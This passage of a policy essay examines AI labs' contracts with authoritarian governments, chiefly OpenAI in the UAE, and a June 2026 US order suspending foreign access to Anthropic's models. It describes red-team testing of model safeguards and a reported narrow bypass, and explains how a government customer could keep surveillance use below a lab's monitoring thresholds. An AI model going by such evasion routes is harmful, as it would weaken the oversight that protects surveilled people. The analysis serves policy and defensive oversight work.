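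OpenAI's more general red lines fill part of this gap. Its February post on localization rules out persecution and mass surveillance in every deployment, without limiting either ban to domestic targets. A careful company would use that broader wording in its contracts and define persecution by international standards, so that local law couldn't narrow the definition.

Anthropic's usage policy bans using Claude for many kinds of surveillance and for finding content for a government to censor. But Anthropic can agree to different limits with particular government customers if it thinks the safeguards are adequate. That flexibility makes sense for an agency under close outside supervision, but if a government has no such supervision, the public can learn little from the published policy about what that customer may do.

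OpenAI compares its decisions on difficult cases to "case law" that will make the principles clearer over time, but it promises to share the precedents only within the company, subject to legal and security limits. A government's critics therefore can't learn from them or object to them. OpenAI could publish short summaries that leave out the customer's name.

### Noticing a breach inside someone else's country

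Abu Dhabi's pilot runs on chips inside the UAE. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports that eligible business and school customers can now have their prompts and answers processed entirely in the country, an option OpenAI otherwise offers only in the United States and Europe. Because OpenAI still provides the service, it can measure use and, if the contract allows, run checks on the text even when the processing happens in the UAE. A customer that runs the model itself could switch those checks off.

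Even without reading a government's messages to its model, a lab can learn a lot from the number of tokens the government uses. A permit office that checks 10,000 applications a day, at 5,000 tokens each, would use 50 million tokens a day. Reading 50 messages a day from each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents, at 100 tokens a message, would take 55 billion tokens a day, and the lab would notice use 1,100 times as high.

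Watching 1,000 dissidents the same way would take only 5 million tokens a day, a tenth of the permit office's normal use, and could easily go unnoticed. An agency could also search everyone's messages with a free Chinese model and send only the few that looked interesting to OpenAI's model.

Detecting targeted surveillance requires examining the text of requests. Automatic filters could run inside the UAE and send only alerts to the lab, which would respect most privacy rules. But a request to summarize a man's messages and list his contacts with extremists looks the same whether he was planning a bombing or signing a petition. A reviewer would need to know who he was, and the agency has good reasons to hide his identity in either case.

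Intermediaries make it harder for an AI company to know which government agencies use its products. Inception42 and OpenAI plan to build products together for large Emirati organizations. If Inception42 sells one to a ministry, OpenAI may see a single large customer even if twenty agencies use it. OpenAI should insist that each agency have its own account.

### What is known about misuse

OpenAI has caught state-linked users on its ordinary service. In February 2025 it reported banning users, probably in China, who had worked on a tool to monitor Western social media for calls to protest against Beijing. That October it reported that a user with likely links to the Chinese government had asked for help with a proposal to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure about missile and influence projects covered users in the UAE.

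All of this came from accounts that the labs could monitor. There seems to be no public case of a lab catching an authoritarian government misusing a model under an official contract. This may be because government customers behave well, or because labs see less of what these customers do or are less willing to publish it. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that these contracts are safe.

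The strongest reason to be suspicious of the UAE is ToTok, a free messaging app that appeared in 2019 and quickly gained millions of users. That December, The New York Times' *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool* reported that the Emirati government used the app to try to track users' conversations, movements, relationships and images. The UAE restricted WhatsApp and Skype, so people who wanted to call their families had few other choices.

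The newspaper relied on its own investigation and on American officials who knew of a classified intelligence assessment. ToTok's developers denied the charge. Apple and Google removed the app, although Google cited only a "policy issue", according to DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019).

G42, which Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, was reportedly the only registered shareholder of the app ToTok. Pax AI, a data mining firm tied to the app, had its offices in the same building as the UAE's signals intelligence agency. This doesn't prove that G42's managers knew of any spying, and a company can change in seven years. But G42 is now OpenAI's landlord in Abu Dhabi, and its subsidiary will help bring OpenAI's models into Emirati schools and ministries.

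American officials have examined G42 closely since then, mainly for its ties to China. They could confirm that G42 keeps every chip where it belongs and still miss what its partners do with Emiratis' data. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, often in more detail than they would tell a friend, so even without spyware, a state-run assistant could collect far more revealing information than ToTok.

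### Whether engagement helps

OpenAI argues that most countries can't build frontier models and will depend on someone else's. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a forum in Malaysia that "infrastructure is destiny" and used the UAE as his example of how the program helps countries shape their own future. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reports that the company also presents the program as a way to counter Chinese influence.

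Ordinary people also benefit. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, about 34 each. If this saves a teacher a few hours, it is hard to see why she should lose that time because she can't vote out her president. A lab that serves such a government may also see misuse it would otherwise never hear about, and it has a service it can withdraw.

Critics can still object that the government gains too. A state that answers permit applications in minutes will be more popular, and one that needs fewer officials depends on fewer people who might refuse an order. Abu Dhabi's rulers would get both benefits without granting voting rights or a free press. The lab also lends them its reputation. When Altman praises the UAE for setting a "bold, global standard", the government can quote him to critics of its record.

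Supporters of engagement often add that the government could use a Chinese model anyway. This is largely true of police work, since a free model can sort messages well enough. But a free model can also write lesson plans, so the argument weakens a lab's claim to do good as well as the case that it does harm. The global version of ChatGPT is harder to replace, because Chinese models avoid subjects that Beijing dislikes and a state's own model may do the same for its rulers. If OpenAI wants to help citizens, keeping that version available and uncensored would probably help them more than any contract with a ministry.

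Google tried engagement in China in January 2006, when it launched a censored Chinese search engine, arguing that people were better off with most of its results than with none. It told users when it had removed something, much as OpenAI now promises to do, and it kept its email service off Chinese servers. In January 2010 Google disclosed that attackers in China had broken into its systems, partly to read the email of human rights activists. It stopped censoring its results that March and sent users to its Hong Kong site. China later blocked nearly all of Google's services.

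Google's four years of engagement in China gave users a better search engine and a notice about what was missing, but gave the company no visible influence over censorship, which became stricter. People who favor engagement can fairly reply that leaving didn't help either, since users were left with Baidu, a Chinese search engine that the government could control more easily. Google's best decision was to keep personal data out of China, because the police couldn't simply order its local staff to hand over activists' email. OpenAI is doing the opposite for Emirati institutions that ask for local processing, which puts their data within reach of the Emirati government.

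### Terms a lab could demand

A lab has the most bargaining power before a government depends on it. It could ask for four things:

1. A list of agencies and tasks. Anything not on the list needs a new agreement, and police and intelligence agencies stay off it.
2. Logs that the customer can't edit. They would show which agency used the model, when and how much, and keep the text encrypted until an alert justified opening it.
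3. An outside audit every year, including the comparison of political answers, with a published summary.
4. A right to suspend one agency at once, without going to a local court first.

A threat to cut off service should apply to single agencies, because a threat to cut off a whole country isn't believable. The government knows that OpenAI would hesitate to close every school's account over one police unit's conduct.

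OpenAI's principles already mention most of these tools. They suggest audit logs and misuse-detection software for riskier uses, and allow OpenAI to "narrow, suspend, or end" a partnership. They also warn against deploying powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) describes a program OpenAI started in August 2026 to help democratic oversight bodies check how their governments use AI. The UAE has no independent parliament or court that could check how its security services use AI, so OpenAI can't serve those services if it applies its own standard strictly.

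Microsoft has used a right to suspend service, though against a democracy's army. In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated without reading the customer's data. Its business records, including the Israeli defense ministry's storage use in the Netherlands, supported parts of the story, and in September it cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. The suspension worked because Microsoft controlled the servers and the data was in Europe. But journalists with sources inside the unit and the company found the problem, and reporters in Abu Dhabi would have a much harder time doing the same.

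Anthropic has shown that a lab can hold to its terms under pressure. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. Biddle notes that the dispute greatly improved Anthropic's image. A dispute with Abu Dhabi would test a lab differently, because Abu Dhabi owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI and would host OpenAI's servers.

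No lab appears to have suspended an account that an authoritarian government held under an official contract. OpenAI and Abu Dhabi haven't published their agreements, so Emiratis can't find out whether OpenAI has the right to suspend their government's account.

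## Preparing for a US order that cuts off foreign access to a model

A lab may also have to suspend customers it would like to keep. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. The order applied equally to a Canadian programmer, an Emirati ministry and a Chinese spy. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

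### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anyone could use Fable, but Mythos was open only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations early access, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government was concerned that hackers could use an unrestricted model of this kind to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Fable had safeguards against this use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and outside firms attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

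*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers then found a narrower way around them, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the finding was. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the administration maintains Anthropic failed to respond seriously to the warning. Anthropic describes the method as little more than asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It says the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

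At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world could access either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice. It disabled both models for all customers that night and kept its older models running.

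Two weeks later, on June 26, a second letter from Lutnick left Fable blocked and removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 only for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

OpenAI limited its next release on the same day. At the government's request, it gave its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had shared with officials, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which doesn't name OpenAI. OpenAI called this a short-term step and considered the government's reviews unsustainable, according to Axios.

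On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both of Anthropic's models. Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice quoted by Willison (2026).

| Period | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Everyone in supported countries | Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | None | None |
| June 26–30 | None | Approved US organizations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
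| From July 1 | General access returning | Access no longer limited by the order |

### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for certain exports. The department doesn't have to publish a rule or ask for comments first. It has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The June letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

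The letter applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees don't count as foreign persons. A French engineer with a green card could therefore have kept using Mythos, but a colleague on a work visa could not.

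The letter cited two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the export rules, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

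Neither provision obviously supports the letter. The first is broader, but the department still has to show that a model is "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter never identified that item. The second provision concerns a short list of hostile countries, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter would also be the first time Commerce had controlled a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code.

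### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable to find a bug. Her request goes to a data center in Virginia, where the model runs and returns a few paragraphs of text. The model's weights stay in the data center, but the government's order depends on treating this exchange as an export of the model.

For years, BIS had told companies the opposite. Its advisory opinions on renting computing power also said that letting customers use software over a network wasn't an export if the provider kept the technology and source code to itself. A 2016 BIS rule added that neither a brief look at an item nor "potential access" to technology necessarily releases the technology. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

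The government's best reply concerns distillation. If a Chinese lab can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, access eventually gives away some of the technology. Anthropic itself has warned about this more loudly than anyone. But Harvard Law Review compares the problem with ordinary software. With a lot of work, engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover that version. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly because someone might reconstruct a model from millions of them.

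The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another legal theory, which treats an individual answer as the export. If Fable gave someone in Tehran instructions for making a controlled part, those instructions could be controlled technology regardless of what produced them. This is a better theory than the letter's, but it would justify controlling dangerous answers, not the whole model, which is mostly used for ordinary tasks such as drafting emails and fixing web pages.

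Anthropic might also have argued that the regulations don't apply to software already available to the public, as Fable had been for three days. That argument would have been much weaker for Mythos, which only selected partners could use.

Critics therefore have the better reading of the law for customers who only send prompts. The government's position is much stronger for employees who handle the weights, because giving someone the weights probably releases the technology. It is also stronger for data centers abroad. To run a new model at Stargate UAE, OpenAI would have to send the weights to Abu Dhabi, and a letter requiring a license for that wouldn't depend on an unusual definition of "export".

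Other laws would be hard to use instead. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services for Russia under its sanctions powers, but the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary classification for models above a stated level of ability. Instead, in November 2026 BIS deleted its unenforced entry for model weights, and its new rule on remote access covers chips. No published US rule now specifies which models a lab must keep from foreigners.

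### The bill in the Senate

A bill in Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would settle part of the dispute by letting BIS regulate remote access as well as exports. The text the House passed defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The commerce secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would seem to cover a foreign student in Boston using a model in Virginia, as well as the programmer in Toronto.

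The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*), five months before the order. Republican Senator Dave McCormick and Democratic Senator Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, says that the existing statute "does not explicitly address" remote access. Opponents of the June order can quote that against the government and argue that Congress would hardly need to grant a power that BIS already had. The government could answer that Congress often passes laws to confirm a disputed power.

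As of December 2026, the House bill still appears to be with the Senate Banking Committee. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

Passing the bill wouldn't prevent a repeat of what happened to Anthropic in June. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, including the risk they address and their effect on the economy. An "is informed" letter isn't a regulation, so the secretary might not have to tell the committees about the next one. The bill would mainly give BIS firmer legal ground for sending such a letter. Senators who disliked how the department handled Anthropic could extend the reporting duty to these letters and put a time limit on them.

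### The customer that sued

Anthropic didn't challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, which it called integral to its platform. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows and that Fable and its answers are protected informational materials. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable reduced its chances of survival, although the company had had access to the model for only three days.

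Legion's case is difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from the law that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. Legion has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the order was badly reasoned.

The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling seems to have followed. The government can now argue that a judge has nothing left to undo. Legion could reply that the department can send the same letter again at any time. Until a court rules on a case like this, a lab has to plan as if such letters are valid, because ignoring one could bring criminal charges.

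### Was the order justified?

The government had a serious concern that a foreign intelligence service could get past Fable's safeguards and use the model to find flaws in power grids or banks before their owners did. A public rule would have taken months to draft, and publishing it would have alerted hackers that the safeguards could be bypassed. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

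Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the order was "based on a phone call" and said the government had made its own assessment of the risk, pointing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models. The department hasn't published that assessment, and Axios reports that it isn't clear how Anthropic resolved the concerns, so outsiders can't tell whether the 18 days offline made anyone safer.

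The weakest part of the government's case is its choice to target Anthropic. If Anthropic is right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what the demonstration showed, a spy could have switched to GPT-5.5 the same evening. Officials may have feared that the bypass would unlock more than the demonstration showed, but they gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. Just Security notes speculation that the administration singled Anthropic out after their dispute over military uses earlier in the year. The quick settlement is weak evidence against that.

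Checking nationality was also a poor way to find spies, because intelligence officers can use an American's stolen identity or a front company in Delaware. An honest Canadian would declare her citizenship and lose access. The order applied even to staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, who had helped test the safeguards. Axios reports that losing the models hurt allies' cyber defenses.

Other agencies might have caught some of these problems. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but Kessler told the committee that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same process and that the law didn't require that review here. If asked to comment on the draft, a State Department official could have pointed out its effect on allies within an hour. In an emergency, the Commerce Department could reasonably act first and consult within a few days,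 but the order stayed in force for more than two weeks.

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block an unsafe release through a transparent process set out in law. This is consistent with its objection to the letter. But it also has to accept that a fair process might sometimes lead to a decision against it, and that officials won't always be able to publish their evidence.

### What to have ready before a letter arrives

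Anthropic had to respond within hours, so a lab that starts preparing only after a letter arrives will probably have to cut off all its users too. How much service it can keep running depends on what it already knows about them.

| What the order restricts | What the lab has to know about a user |
|---|---|
| Use from particular countries | Where the user is |
| Use by citizens of particular countries | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency |
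| Use by all foreign persons, as on June 12 | Whether the user is a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee |
| Use by foreigners outside named organizations, as on June 26 | Which organization the user works for |

Labs already check users' locations, and Anthropic checks who owns its business customers, but neither check helps with the third row. A network address in Texas doesn't show a user's citizenship, and a French passport doesn't show whether its holder has a green card. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

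Checking everyone after the order arrives would take far too long. Suppose 100 million people submit documents and software resolves 95% of the cases. At ten minutes each, the remaining 5 million would take 1,000 full-time reviewers about 21 weeks, while the June order lasted less than three weeks.

Starting with business customers makes more sense, because they already know their employees' immigration status. A lab could ask each business to put US persons and foreign persons on separate accounts and to certify that it has checked. For individuals, the lab could make the check voluntary and explain clearly that verified Americans would keep access under an order like June's. The lab should store only the result and the country, not a copy of the passport. A database of users' nationalities would be valuable to the same intelligence services the order was meant to stop, and authoritarian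 governments might demand it to find their own citizens abroad.

The lab's foreign employees need a separate plan, because the June order barred them from the models for two weeks. Some of them may run the monitoring that catches misuse, so removing them without replacements could make the model less safe. For every critical shift, the lab should know which US persons could take over and give them the necessary access in advance. It should also keep a draft license application that lists foreign employees by job, starting with those who protect the weights and investigate misuse. The June 26 letter shows that the department will exempt such employees, and a lab with the paperwork ready could request the exemption on the first evening of an order. Employees who lose access should keep their pay and move to work on older models.

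Legion's claim of a contractual right to Fable shows why a lab's customer contracts need to let it suspend a model at once under a government order, without owing damages. In return, the lab should promise credits for the lost service, an automatic switch to an older model, and as much notice as the law allows. Customers that can't tolerate the switch should test it before they depend on the newer model. The lab's contracts with cloud companies that resell its models need the same terms and a way to block the same users.

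Finally, the lab needs a list of customers to restore first, because the government may ask for one. The June exemption went to organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. That was a sensible place to start, because an outage there can harm many people and their users are easy to identify. The lab could rank its customers by those two criteria and record a security contact at each. It should include hospitals, power companies and testing institutes in allied countries, and be ready to argue for them, since the first exemption covered only American organizations. A Gulf customer, such as an Emirati power company, might qualify on the same grounds as a British one, but the lab would have to show that the state's security services couldn't use the company's account.

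Good records could also shorten the dispute. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The model was only three days old when the letter arrived, so Anthropic could search every Fable conversation for signs of the reported method. A lab that gave officials the result the same night would have a much better chance of persuading them to accept a narrower order.

### Who decides on access now

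For 18 days, Anthropic's country list and ownership rule had no effect on who could use its best models. The government has since kept some control over access without issuing another public order. An executive order on June 2 had already set up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners. In July, sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners that get early access to their models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House described participation as voluntary.

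A lab would take a risk by testing that description. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next lab cooperate, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict who gets a model, and that companies now know this. OpenAI's limited release in June shows that a request can be enough to get a lab to cooperate while a competitor's models are offline.

Reddie worries that controls on the use of AI turn companies into gatekeepers that must monitor users and judge their intentions. In June the government decided who could use the model, but Anthropic still had to identify the barred users and bear the cost of turning them away. That division of work is likely to last, because the Commerce Department can't check millions of accounts itself.

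Foreign governments that rely on such a service would be wise to keep enough trained staff to do the work without it. If OpenAI received a letter like Anthropic's, the permit officials in Abu Dhabi could lose their assistant within hours, even though the UAE is in the most favored Country Group. The lab would still be free to refuse an authoritarian government that Washington has approved, because an export license permits a sale without requiring it.
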